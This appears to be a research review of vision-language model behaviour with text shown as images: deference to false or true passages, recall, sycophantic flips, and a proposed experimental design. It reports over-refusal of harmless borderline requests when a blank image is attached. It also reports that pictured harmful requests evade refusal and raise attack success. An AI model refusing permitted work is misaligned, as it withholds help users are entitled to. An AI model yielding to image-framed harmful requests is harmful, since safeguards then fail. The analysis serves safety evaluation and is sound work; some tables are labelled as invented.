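Some of the passages in this test are true. When a model's belief was wrong, the researchers gave it the correct passage, because that was the one that contradicted the belief. The rate at which models followed the passage therefore includes both cases where the passage misled the model and cases where it corrected the model.

Suppose that either the passage or the model's belief is right, that the model always gives one of those two answers, and that it follows true and false passages equally often, at rate *r*. If a share *f* of the passages is false, the share of correct answers is

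$$f(1-r) + (1-f)\,r$$

With Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates on ConflictQA, that gives:

| Share of passages that are false | Correct with typed passages (*r* = 21%) | Correct with pictured passages (*r* = 53%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 52% |

A habit of trusting the passage makes the model less accurate when most passages are false and more accurate when most are true. Showing that images make a model less truthful therefore requires separate results for true and false passages.

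The study provides these for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ConflictQA, before and after the researchers fine-tuned it to handle conflicts. They trained it on 1,834 pictures of false passages, with the true answer as the target, and on 786 pairs in which an image and a claim contradicted each other. The study reports the rates for pictures, and the rates below for typed passages are calculated from its normalised gaps.

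| Passage | Followed before training | Followed after training |
|---|---|---|
| False, picture | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| False, typed | about 88% | about 83% |
| True, picture | 80.4% | 83.9% |
| True, typed | about 75% | about 82% |

Before training, the model was about five points more likely to follow a passage shown as an image than the same passage shown as text, whether the passage was true or false. Images made it easier both to mislead and to correct, so it is hard to call the model less truthful with images.

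The false passages in the training set were all pictures, but after training the model also became less likely to follow false typed passages and more likely to follow true ones. This suggests that how a model treats evidence can carry over from images to text, at least partly. The result comes from one model, and transfer from text to images matters more for the text-bound account, but few other experiments on dispositions come this close to testing transfer.

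A smaller experiment used only helpful passages. Models answered 170 questions with the right passage placed among nine irrelevant typed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by 6.6 points when the right passage was a picture in the middle of the list instead of typed text. That could be useful in practice, but the gain might disappear if the irrelevant passages were pictures too, since a single picture among nine typed passages stands out.

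### Two passages that disagree

The researchers also gave models two false passages at once, one as text and one as an image, each supporting a different wrong answer. Many of the open models tended to follow whichever came last. On ConflictQA, InternVL3-38B had a normalised gap of −21 (towards text) when the image came first and +85 (towards the image) when the text came first. Changing the order reversed the preference of eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-SWAP, though the study's tables are inconsistent on a few of these results. In either order, LLaVA-v1.6-7B favoured the text and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image.

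In control runs where both passages were typed or both were pictured, the gaps never exceeded about 20. If these controls compare the earlier passage with the later one, position alone has a fairly small effect, and order matters mainly when one passage is typed and the other is pictured. A study that mixes the two forms should therefore test both orders.

The gaps were also larger on ConflictQA than on NQ-SWAP. The researchers suggest this is because ConflictQA's competing passages are separate texts, while NQ-SWAP's are nearly identical apart from the replaced name.

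They tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Besides fine-tuning, these were a prompt to consider both sources together, preference training (which rewards the true answer over the pictured false one), and steering, which shifts the model's internal state towards following text. Values closer to zero mean a more even treatment of the two forms:

| Remedy | Picture first, before and after | Text first, before and after |
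|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −69.0 → −17.5 | +73.8 → +45.7 |
| Fine-tuning | −69.0 → −67.1 | +73.8 → +52.0 |
| Preference training | −68.9 → −88.1 | +68.5 → +65.6 |
| Strongest steering | −38.6 → −87.0 | +77.8 → +60.0 |

Preference training and steering pushed the model towards text in both orders, which reduced the imbalance in one order and increased it in the other. The study concludes that fine-tuning is the best remedy and that prompting is unreliable. The prompt did better on this model, but it made GPT-5.4 much less balanced, widening its gap from +1.8 to +71.3 when the image came first.

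Treating text and images equally isn't a sensible goal by itself, though, because a model that follows each passage half the time is always wrong when both passages are false.

### A photograph against a document

A model should give less weight to a source it can barely make out, so a fair test has to allow for how clear each source is. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, do this for photographs and typed documents. They measure how strongly the model favours each source's answer when given only that source. If the sources are independent, an ideal observer would add these two preferences, expressed as log-odds.

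Suppose the photograph alone favours "bus" by 2.5 and the document alone favours "truck" by 2. The ideal observer combines these and prefers "bus" by 0.5. A model that gives the photograph 0.6 of its full weight and the document 0.8 gets 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 and switches to "truck". That model has overweighted the text relative to its own evidence, however blurred the photograph was.

Four small open models differed on this measure. Two LLaVA models gave the document 1.23 and 1.32 times the weight of the photograph, Qwen2-VL-7B gave it 0.94 times, and InternVL3-8B gave it 0.68 times. The LLaVA models therefore favour text here too, even after allowing for how well they see. The photograph and document have different content, so they aren't a matched pair, but the same calculation would work for the same passage shown as text and as an image.

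Basavaraj and Chandel also found that some apparent trust in documents is a bias toward a particular answer. They reversed each conflict by swapping the answers that the photograph and the document supported. LLaVA-1.6 gave the same answer both times in 40.6% of pairs, even though the source supporting it had changed.

### Recalling facts about something in a picture

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested whether models recall facts about a building, person or place equally well when the question names it and when the question shows a photograph of it. They kept only photographs whose subject the model could name, so failure to recognise the subject can't explain the results. Eleven of 14 models did worse with the photograph. The last two columns give results when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer.

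| Model | Named version answered by | Named | Pictured | Named, reasoning | Pictured, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | original language model | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large | original language model | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | original language model | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | same model | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | same model | 75% | 71% | 79% | 77% |
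| Gemma 3 12B | same model | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

The largest losses come from comparing a vision-language model with the language model its developers started from. These losses therefore include any damage done by training on images, as with the tables in TABVERSE. When the same model answered both the text and image versions, it lost between 0 and 4 points.

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the loss to the models recognising the subject of an image too late. When a question contains the words "Eiffel Tower", early layers add known facts about the tower at the position of those words, and later layers pick out the fact the question needs. When the question uses a photograph instead, the LLaVA models recognise the subject only in the middle layers, after the layers that would have added the facts.

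Three experiments support this. The early layers contributed to correct answers in the language models but not in the LLaVA models built from them. Simple classifiers could identify the pictured object from early layers in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little accuracy, but only from middle or late layers in the LLaVA models. When the researchers copied the early-layer output from the language model into the matching LLaVA model, the LLaVA model correctly answered 35% of the questions it had failed. Copying the output to a random position recovered 16%, so roughly half of the gain may not come from the proposed mechanism.

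Asking for reasoning helps most of the models because they first write the subject's name, so the early layers can process it as text. This resembles the two-pass condition. Asking for reasoning didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose score fell from 19% to 18%.

A model has to recognise the tower in a photograph, whereas a screenshot spells out its name. Screenshots may still cause a similar loss, since Shi found that a model can draw on pictured words before it has fully turned them into language. But we can't estimate the size of the loss with screenshots from the loss with photographs.

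In *VisualSimpleQA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also pair 500 typed factual questions with questions about pictures, and they attribute any drop in accuracy to the model's vision. They don't filter out subjects the model fails to recognise, so the drop includes failures of recognition. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, it may also include cases where the model recognises the subject but fails to recall the fact.

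### A truthful answer for the wrong reason

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, combine recall with a false passage. A typed passage states, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and the question then either names the tower or shows it. They kept only subjects that the model recognised and facts that it knew. These are some of the shares of answers that came from memory, and so were true:

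| Model and question | Named | Pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, country of a building | 2% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, artist of a work | 4% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, country of a building | 35% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B, artist of a work | 13% | 7% |

Most of the seven models resisted the false passage more often when the question showed a picture, though on some kinds of question there was no difference. Gemma 3 27B was the main exception.

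Paraselli and colleagues trace this apparent gain in truthfulness to the model connecting the picture with the passage too late. When the question names the tower, early layers link the name to the passage and stop adding remembered facts about the tower. When the question shows the tower instead, the link forms too late to keep those facts out. Copying the model's later, better-developed representation of the picture into its first layer reduced the share of answers from memory to nearly the level for names. If the passage had been a correct update, the same delay would have led the model to give outdated answers.

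The three models tested still showed gaps of 16 to 31 points when asked to reason step by step. This differs from Venhoff and colleagues' result, perhaps because reasoning helps a model recall facts but doesn't determine whether it favours its memory or the passage.

So the effect of an image depends on which part of the input it replaces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted a false passage more when the passage was an image, but these models trusted a false passage less when the subject of the question was an image. No experiment here presents both the question and the passage as text in an image, as a screenshot of a whole page would.

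### Common falsehoods

No published test seems to present TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions as images of text. *Sight Beyond Text* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addressed a related but different question. It trained language models on conversations about images, then removed the vision parts and asked the models typed TruthfulQA questions. One multiple-choice score rose from 38.9% to 46.0% for LLaMA2 with a light form of fine-tuning, but fell from 47.0% to 35.8% for Vicuna, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Training on the same conversations without the images gave most of the benefit. The result is now mainly of historical interest, although it is another sign that image training can change how a model behaves with text.

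The closest match for factual questions is the figure-free part of VISTA-Bench, by Liu and colleagues. When the questions were shown as images instead of text, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 70.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 90.0% to 89.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose from 62.0% to 62.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The questions come from MMLU, and many of the images are hard to read. The extra errors could therefore be gaps in recall or misreadings, and nothing suggests that they are popular falsehoods.

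To measure resistance to falsehoods, researchers would have to look at *which* wrong answers a model gives. Suppose it answers 100 questions like the one about Australia:

| | Correct | Popular falsehood ("Sydney") | Other error ("Vienna") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Picture, first possibility | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Picture, second possibility | 70 | 25 | 5 |

Accuracy falls by ten points in both cases. In the first, the extra errors look like misreadings, and the model repeats the falsehood no more often than before. In the second, all the extra errors are the popular falsehood, which would be a reason to suspect the model resists it less well in image mode. But the model might be guessing the most familiar city because it couldn't read the question well, so the comparison would still need a reading check and typed questions of equal difficulty.

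## Refusal, and what an attached image does by itself

Vision-language models tend to refuse harmful requests less often when part of the request is in a picture, but some refuse harmless requests far more often when the user attaches a blank picture. Comparing a typed request with a screenshot of it mixes these two effects, so the comparison can give the wrong size, or even the wrong direction, for the difference in refusal. Refusal is a good disposition for testing the controls because researchers have compared it across input types more often than honesty or firmness.

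### Fewer refusals when the request includes a picture

In August 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues reported how often models refused 972 harmful requests from the benchmark MM-SafetyBench. Each request had a typed version and one that combined typed words with a picture.

| Model | Typed | With picture | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 1% | 41 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30% | 4% | 26 |
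| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 50% | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76% | 49% | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83% | 57% | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 47% | 22 |

The average fall in the four open models is about 32 points. The typed words also differ between the versions, because the picture carries part of the meaning in the combined version. The match is therefore looser than between a typed request and a screenshot of it, and the harmful aim may be less obvious.

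Zhang, Li and colleagues checked that objection in two ways. They asked GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash whether the two versions of each request had the same intent, and both models judged that at least 97% of the pairs did. They also had GPT-5.4 mini sort non-refusing replies from the four open models. On average, 61% fully addressed the request, 31% partly addressed it and 7% were off topic. They conclude that the failure was in the safety mechanism rather than in perception.

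The checks only partly justify this. The intent check shows that the pairs are fair to a capable reader, but LLaVA-1.5-7B may get much less from the same picture. The check is more informative about GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which recognised the shared intent but still refused less often when the request included a picture. Even so, comparing two versions side by side is easier than noticing the harm in one of them alone.

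The sorted replies are better evidence, because a model can hardly address in full a request it has misunderstood. But the "partly" category includes replies that only supply related content, and 69% of LLaVA-NeXT's replies fall into it. The samples also seem small. LLaVA-NeXT failed to refuse about 933 requests, but its published percentages (25, 68.75 and 6.25) can't come from 933 replies and would fit as few as 16.

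A model can also represent the topic of a request without strongly representing that it is harmful. Zhang, Li and colleagues' measurements of Qwen2.5-VL's internal state are consistent with this. 92% of the typed harmful requests moved that state far enough to trigger refusal, compared with 43% of those with pictures. The difference could arise because training tied refusal to text, or because the pictures conveyed the harm less clearly.

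Their steering experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Pushing the models' internal state towards refusal made them refuse 68% to 92% of harmless requests with pictures, compared with at most 18% for pushes of the same size in the opposite direction or an unrelated one. But the push replaces the signal that a harmful picture should have produced, so the experiment can't show why that signal was weak. Typed requests with the same intent but vaguer wording would be a useful comparison. If models refused those about as rarely as the versions with pictures, vagueness could explain the gap.

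### Words in a picture and pictures of scenes

How often models refuse depends heavily on how the picture conveys the harm. In their safety-neuron study, also from August 2026, Li and colleagues tested ten models on 472 harmful aims, combined with several kinds of picture and typed question. When the typed question was neutral and only the picture was harmful, the models refused an average of 65% of the time if the picture showed a scene and 88% if it contained the request in words. The difference was largest for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which refused 10% of the time with scenes and 62% with written requests.

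The pictures also made the models refuse more harmless questions, so the extra refusals aren't purely a gain in safety. Li and colleagues paired the pictures with unrelated, harmless typed questions. Without a picture, the models refused between 1% and 6% of these questions. On average, they refused 18% when the picture showed a harmful scene and 29% when it showed harmful words. Some of the extra refusals therefore look like a reaction to alarming words rather than a judgment about what the user wants. Two versions of Qwen3.5-9B were exceptions, refusing the harmless questions less often with pictures of words than with pictures of scenes.

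### When a model seems safe because it hasn't understood

A model can also give few harmful answers because it doesn't understand the requests. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports this in two models, PALO and PARROT, which gained their multilingual ability late in training. In languages these models handle well, they gave harmful answers to 24% to 33% of harmful typed requests. PALO did so for only 4% in Urdu and 6% in Bengali, but it rarely refused in those languages and often produced irrelevant descriptions or repetitive filler instead.

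Qwen3-VL, whose developers used multilingual data throughout training, showed the opposite pattern: it gave harmful answers 3% of the time in English and 16% of the time in Bengali. When the request was in a picture, in a script that PALO and PARROT could hardly read, the two models almost stopped giving harmful answers, but they also almost stopped refusing.

A picture of an English request could have the same effect on a model that reads images badly. Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests in each mode:

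| | Refuses | Gives a harmful answer | Misunderstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text mode | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Image mode | 45 | 15 | 40 |

Counting only harmful answers makes the two modes look equally safe, while counting only refusals makes image mode look 35 points worse. Among requests the model understands, refusal falls from 84% (80 of 95) in text mode to 75% (45 of 60) in image mode, and this smaller fall is the better estimate of any change in the model's disposition to refuse.

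Misunderstanding doesn't explain the collapse in LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusals in the MM-SafetyBench comparison. Only 16% of its sorted replies were off topic, and even without those it would have refused fewer than 1% of the requests with pictures.

Malik and colleagues attached a black image to every request in the typed condition and treated it as neutral, but that assumption can't be relied on for several models.

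### The same request with a blank canvas

Zhang, Feng and colleagues, in September 2026, tested what an attachment does by itself. They sent models the same typed requests with and without a plain white canvas. They used one identical file for every request, so it could tell the model nothing about any particular request, and the model had no words to read from it. They compared 100 neutral instructions with 100 borderline requests, which are harmless but sound as if they might not be. These are the percentages that each model refused:

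| Model | Neutral, no image | Neutral, canvas | Borderline, no image | Borderline, canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 2 | 12 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 14 | 11 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 | 5 | 53 | 82 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 | 3 | 48 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 2 | 38 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

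With the canvas, Claude refused about five times as many borderline requests but no more neutral ones. Suppose the canvas had multiplied the odds of refusal by the same factor for every request. The borderline results put that factor at

$$\frac{63/37}{12/88} \approx 12.5$$

and Claude's refusals of neutral instructions should then have risen from 2% to about 20%. They stayed at 2%. The canvas seems to lower the level of apparent risk at which Claude refuses, which affects only requests that are already near that level. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite behaved differently. The same calculation predicts that it would refuse about 4% of neutral instructions with the canvas, but it refused 14%, so it seems to have become more cautious in general.

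The neutral instructions also help guard against a scoring error. If a model points out that the image is blank and asks for another, a judge could mistake this for a refusal. But such a model would probably respond the same way to neutral instructions, and most of the models hardly refused those more often when a blank image was attached.

The 100 borderline requests covered only deception and harassment. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues repeated the test with 300 requests from ten categories, the canvas raised the refusal rate by 52 percentage points for Claude, 36 for GPT-4o mini and 35 for Flash-Lite. When a judge model from another developer rescored those replies, the increases were 57, 34 and 35 points.

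Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B showed no clear effect on borderline requests, and InternVL3-8B's 7-point rise could be due to chance. The effect is hard to predict even within one model family. In a separate run, the canvas raised refusals by 8 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 1 point for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 28 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. None of the four commercial models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the size of the effect in current commercial models is unclear.

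The extra caution does prevent some harm. On harmful requests from the same benchmark, the canvas reduced harmful answers from 18% to none for Claude, and by 5 or 6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and Flash-Lite. But it made Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B less cautious, raising their harmful answers by 33 and 39 points.

### Controls for length, server and wording

An image adds tokens, and a model might refuse more often just because its input is longer. To test this, Zhang, Feng and colleagues added filler text with about as many tokens as the canvas. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the borderline requests with nothing added, 54% with about 2,310 tokens of filler, and 86% with a canvas of about the same token count.

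A commercial server might also run its own safety filter, which could react to attachments. The team ran Gemma 3 12B through a commercial host and on their own server without a filter. The canvas raised refusals by 7 points in both cases, from 6% to 13% and from 5% to 12%. Because that rise is small, the comparison can't rule out that a commercial host contributed to Claude's larger one. The Qwen3-VL-8B results are better evidence that the effect doesn't need a filter. Its refusals rose by 32, 28 and 29 points in three separate runs on the team's own server.

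The third control concerns wording, since a model might react to the mention of an image instead of the image itself. The team wrote a system message that mentioned an image in terms that were true whether or not the user had attached one:

| Qwen3-VL-8B, borderline requests | No canvas | Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of an image | 51% | 81% |
| Mention of an image | 59% | 79% |

When both conditions included the mention, adding the canvas still raised the refusal rate by 20 points, and no request went from refused to answered. The mention alone had an 8-point effect, which could be chance.

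The team ran these three controls only on open models, so length and wording could still contribute to Claude's result. Wording had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly reacted to the canvas. Even without an image, its refusals of borderline requests rose from 14% to 24% with a system message instructing it to respond to the text, and to 40% when the message also described any attached file as a meaningless placeholder. Replacing "file" with "image" made almost no difference (39%).

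Flash-Lite's refusal rate on borderline requests was 22 points higher with a black canvas than with a white one, and Qwen3-VL-8B's was 16 points higher with a large canvas than with a small one. Some extra caution could be reasonable if a model might have learned that requests with pictures are riskier, but a sensible policy wouldn't depend on the colour or size of a meaningless picture. Telling models to ignore the canvas removed only 6 to 12 points of the rise in refusals for Claude, GPT-4o mini and Flash-Lite.

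### Attachment and format change together

When a user sends a screenshot instead of typing, the request gains an attachment and its words change from text to image. A blank-image control splits the difference in refusal rates, *R*, into two steps:

$$R_{\text{screenshot}} - R_{\text{typed}} = (R_{\text{typed+blank}} - R_{\text{typed}}) + (R_{\text{screenshot}} - R_{\text{typed+blank}})$$

Li and colleagues' refusal rates allow a rough version of this calculation. In the third column of the table, the harmful request is written in the picture and the typed question is neutral. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

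| Model | Typed | Typed, blank image | Request in picture | Attachment step | Format step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 72.3% | +10.0 | −23.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 61.7% | −7.4 | −10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 78.8% | −5.5 | −6.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | +3.7 | +1.3 |
| Average of all ten models | 92.6% | 92.5% | 87.5% | −0.1 | −5.0 |

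Qwen3-VL-2B's raw fall was only 13 points, despite a 23-point fall in the format step, because the attachment made the model more cautious. For GLM and Qwen2.5-VL, the attachment step accounts for over 40% of the raw fall. These opposite effects cancel out almost exactly in the average, so the average alone wrongly suggests that attachments don't matter.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals fell by 32 points in the MM-SafetyBench comparison, instead of 12 here. The looser matching there may explain much of the difference. But Li and colleagues chose requests that models reliably refuse when typed, which leaves less room for a picture to change the outcome. This choice may also slightly inflate the typed refusal rates. Some of their pictures used handwriting or a poster style, and the neutral question adds typed words, so the third column isn't a strict screenshot condition.

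A blank image may also be the wrong baseline for a screenshot, and for some models a picture of irrelevant text would be a fairer one. Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached pictures of short, unrelated sentences to borderline requests. Claude refused 50% of the requests with a blank image of the same size and 70% to 76% with the sentences. Flash-Lite's refusal rate rose from 38% to between 57% and 71%, while GPT-4o mini's hardly changed.

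Accuracy gives no warning of these effects, since white images left accuracy almost unchanged in TokenSwap.

### Refusals counted as fabrications

In the blank-canvas test, a refusal is a mistake because the typed request is complete and harmless. But declining to answer is usually right when the question is about a photograph that the researcher has replaced with a black image. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) ran this second kind of test on nine open models, with 1,000 questions each.

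The paper's first version classed 75.9% of the results as "visual sycophancy", meaning that the model registered the blank image but made up an answer anyway, and none as proper refusals. A corrected version withdrew both claims and put visual sycophancy at 28.1% and refusals at 47.8%.

The mistake was in how they identified made-up answers. Their program compared the probability the model gave its own reply with the probability it gave fixed statements, such as that the image was black, and counted the reply as a fabrication if it was more probable. But a model that always chooses its most probable next word will nearly always give its own reply a higher probability than a sentence somebody else wrote, even when the reply is a refusal. The model's reply was more probable in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that reached the test, and 4,299 of them were refusals.

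For Qwen3-VL-32B, the correction reduced the share of visual sycophancy from 98.9% to 0.9%. The earlier version had already reported that this model made up answers to only 1.1% of the questions with black images, so comparing that figure with the 98.9% would have revealed the problem. The correction also changed the rank correlation between accuracy and visual sycophancy across models from +0.60 to −0.65, so more accurate models now seem less prone to it, not more. Hong and Quan reran no experiments and changed only how they classified the replies.

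The corrected version uses a language model to judge the content of each reply. Where this judge found a definite answer, human annotators agreed 94% of the time. Someone comparing text and image modes should use a judge like this and also read a sample of the replies, especially when a score built on probabilities gives a dramatic result. Despite the name "visual sycophancy", no user expresses an opinion in this test, so even the corrected figure isn't evidence about pushback.

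### Safety training on text, pictures or both

Tests of finished models can't show which training examples produced a disposition, but Yang and colleagues provide some rare evidence. They trained models on neutral questions about threatening pictures, using 700 generated images and 4,200 question-and-answer pairs. For comparison, they trained others on text-only safety data and on a mixture of both kinds of data.

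Training on pictures protected all four models best against harmful requests involving images, beating the mixture by 4 to 7 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that safety learned in one modality doesn't transfer to the other. This fits the text-bound account, but the two kinds of training differ in content as well as form. The picture examples contain ordinary descriptions with no instructions to refuse, while the text examples teach safety explicitly. The tests also all use images, so they don't show whether the text training works on typed requests. If it had little effect there too, the problem would be weak training rather than poor transfer.

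Yang and colleagues explain the result by saying that text training changes only the language model and leaves the visual pathway unchanged. But their picture training also changed only the language model, so the difference must come from the examples, and perhaps from having visual tokens present while the language model was learning.

They suggest that the mixture did worse because its explicit refusals competed with the caution that models learn from threatening pictures. If so, the content of the examples matters as well as their modality. If the mixture was the same total size, it also contained fewer pictures, which could also explain the worse result.

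Zhang, Li and colleagues trained more directly on harmful requests with pictures. Using 200 examples from MM-SafetyBench, they shifted the internal states of four open models past the point that triggers refusal. Average refusal of such requests rose above 99%, while the models still refused fewer than 4% of harmless ones. On a separate benchmark of everyday situations, refusal rose from 24% to 75%. This is good evidence that training with pictures can restore refusal, but without a matching text-only version, we can't tell how much typed examples would have achieved. Lau and colleagues included such a comparison, but only for mathematics.

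## A design that separates modality from difficulty

To learn whether a model defers more readily when the question is a screenshot, researchers have to compare the screenshot with typed text that is equally hard for that model. The published pushback studies don't make this comparison. An experiment with five versions of each question could, and running it before and after text-only training would show whether firmness learned from text carries over to images.

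### Five versions of each question

The experiment starts with 1,000 questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The model gets each question in five forms, or arms:

- typed text;
- typed text with a blank image of the same size as the screenshot;
- rendered text, meaning a screenshot of the question in a plain, clearly legible font;
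- two-pass, in which the model transcribes the screenshot and then answers from its own transcript in a new text query;
- degraded text, in which the typed question contains enough errors ("Wht is the captl of Astrlia?") that the model is right only as often as it is with screenshots.

After the model answers, the user types "I don't think that's right." The instructions, requested answer length and scoring are the same in all five arms, and the model's first answer stays in the conversation as typed text. The researcher also replays every conversation without the objection and subtracts the changes that happen anyway. The researcher should set the amount of damage in the last arm using a separate batch of questions, because adjusting it on the test questions would fit it to their random errors.

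Most of the questions should be harder than the Australia example. If the model can answer nearly every question, an objection will rarely change its answer, and if it can answer almost none, there are few right answers to change. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Pinocchio*, where they trained a small model to predict whether other models' answers are right. They favoured tests on which strong models score between 20% and 80%.

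The following results are invented, and for simplicity they assume that no answer changes without an objection:

| Arm | Right at first | Right answers given up | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Typed text with blank image | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| Rendered text | 700 | 175 | 25% |
| Two-pass | 780 | 86 | 11% |
| Degraded text | 700 | 126 | 18% |

### What each comparison isolates

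The raw gap between rendered and typed text is 15 points, but it combines every influence on the model. The other arms help to divide it up:

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image − typed | 2 points | The effect of an attachment | A blank image affects the model as the screenshot's mere presence does |
| Degraded − typed | 8 points | The effect of difficulty | The errors matter only because they make the question harder |
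| Rendered − degraded | 7 points | What remains at equal difficulty, including the attachment | The two arms are equally hard question by question, not just on average |
| Rendered − two-pass | 14 points | Whatever disappears when the model works from typed text | The transcript keeps everything that matters |
| Two-pass − typed | 1 point | Transcription errors and the extra step | The new query is otherwise identical to the typed one |

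If the effects simply add up, difficulty accounts for 8 of the 15 points and the attachment for 2, which leaves 5 unexplained. Attaching the blank image to the degraded text as well tests this. The effects add up if the flip rate rises from 18% to 20%. If it rises to 25% instead, the attachment matters more when the model is uncertain, and difficulty and attachment together explain the whole gap.

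Even a real remainder of 5 points wouldn't prove the text-bound account, because the font or some other artefact could also produce it. And 1,000 questions are barely enough to detect a remainder that small, since its 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way if we treat the arms as separate samples.

Studies often report only the raw gap. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, for example, reports that rendering harmful requests as images raised the attack success rate by an average of 7 percentage points. That figure is useful to anyone defending a model, but it can't show how much of the increase came from the presence of an attachment, the difficulty of reading text in an image, or a disposition tied to text.

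The two-pass arm does least to separate the three accounts, since all of them predict a flip rate close to that of typed text, but it can reveal problems with the transcripts. Sun and colleagues found that several models scored zero on a programming test when they worked from their own transcripts, probably because the transcripts had lost the indentation. They also found only a weak correlation (0.238) between the transcripts' error rate and accuracy on the pictures, and suggest that a few critical words or symbols matter more than the overall error rate. A pushback study should therefore check that the transcript has the country's name right, rather than count wrong letters.

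### Keeping questions the model gets right in both modes

Degrading the text is one of several ways to match difficulty. The simplest alternative is to keep only the questions that the model answers correctly in both modes. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, do something similar when they compare two models under typed pressure. They calculate how strongly each model favours the right answer over a tempting wrong one,

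$$S = \log P(\text{right}) - \log P(\text{wrong}),$$

and keep the items on which *S* is above zero for both.

This filter removes the questions the model got wrong at the start, but it doesn't make the rest equally hard in both modes. A question still passes if Canberra leads Sydney by 4 in text mode and by only 0.5 in image mode.

The filter also favours easy questions. De Marez and colleagues additionally required at least one correct answer in 20 free-form attempts, and the median question they kept had 19 correct answers. Results from such a set may be weak evidence about questions the model is unsure about, where most flips probably happen.

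Some questions pass the filter by luck. Suppose a model always answers 60 questions correctly as text but gets each one right only half the time as a screenshot. With one attempt in each mode, about 30 of them will pass. If an objection simply makes the model try again, it will get about 15 of those wrong in image mode and none wrong in text mode. The researcher would record about 15 extra flips in image mode, even though the model gave the user's opinion no weight.

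Requiring several correct answers in a row makes the selection stricter and lets fewer questions pass by luck. A question that the model gets right 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of passing a filter that requires five correct answers in a row, while one that it gets right 99% of the time has a 95% chance.

It is worse to sort questions by difficulty using results from only one of the modes being compared. Ahsan and colleagues label a table question as hard if two models, each shown three pictures of the table, got at most three of the six answers right. Some questions will be labelled hard only because the models were unlucky with the pictures, and those models will then tend to do better on the typed versions even if the mode makes no difference. Difficulty labels should come from both modes, and from different runs than the ones used to measure flips.

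### Matching on confidence

Another method compares typed questions and screenshots on which the model starts with the same stated confidence. This fails if the image changes how well that confidence matches the model's accuracy. For example, a model might give 90% confidence both on typed questions it gets right 90% of the time and on screenshots it gets right 60% of the time. Matching on confidence would then pair reliable typed answers with less reliable screenshot answers, which would flip more often. This problem is likely to be common, because most tested models barely lower their stated confidence when questions get harder.

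Matching on confidence can also remove an effect the researcher wants to study. If limited image training makes a model firm about text but hesitant about images, matching removes that difference from the result. The comparison then shows only whether the model responds differently to an objection when it is equally sure of its answers to both versions, which is a narrower question than whether training on text makes it firm on both text and images.

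With open models, researchers can use the probabilities of the answers instead of stated confidence, and measure the two influences separately. De Marez and colleagues split the difference between two models after pressure into a difference in their starting leads and a difference in how far the pressure moved them. The same equation works for two modes of one model. Let *S* be the lead before the objection, *S′* the lead after it, and Δ the change from one to the other:

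$$S'_I - S'_T = (S_I - S_T) + (\Delta_I - \Delta_T)$$

Suppose the objection reduces Canberra's lead from 4 to 1 in text mode and from 3 to −0.5 in image mode, which flips the answer. The final lead is 1.5 lower in image mode, with 1 of that coming from the smaller starting lead and 0.5 from a larger drop after the objection. Two thirds of the difference is therefore due to difficulty, or at least to whatever made the starting lead smaller.

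De Marez and colleagues warn that a more confident model can move further under the same pressure simply because its probabilities are more spread out. They correct for this by dividing each change by the standard deviation of the model's starting leads. Comparing modes would require the same correction within each mode.

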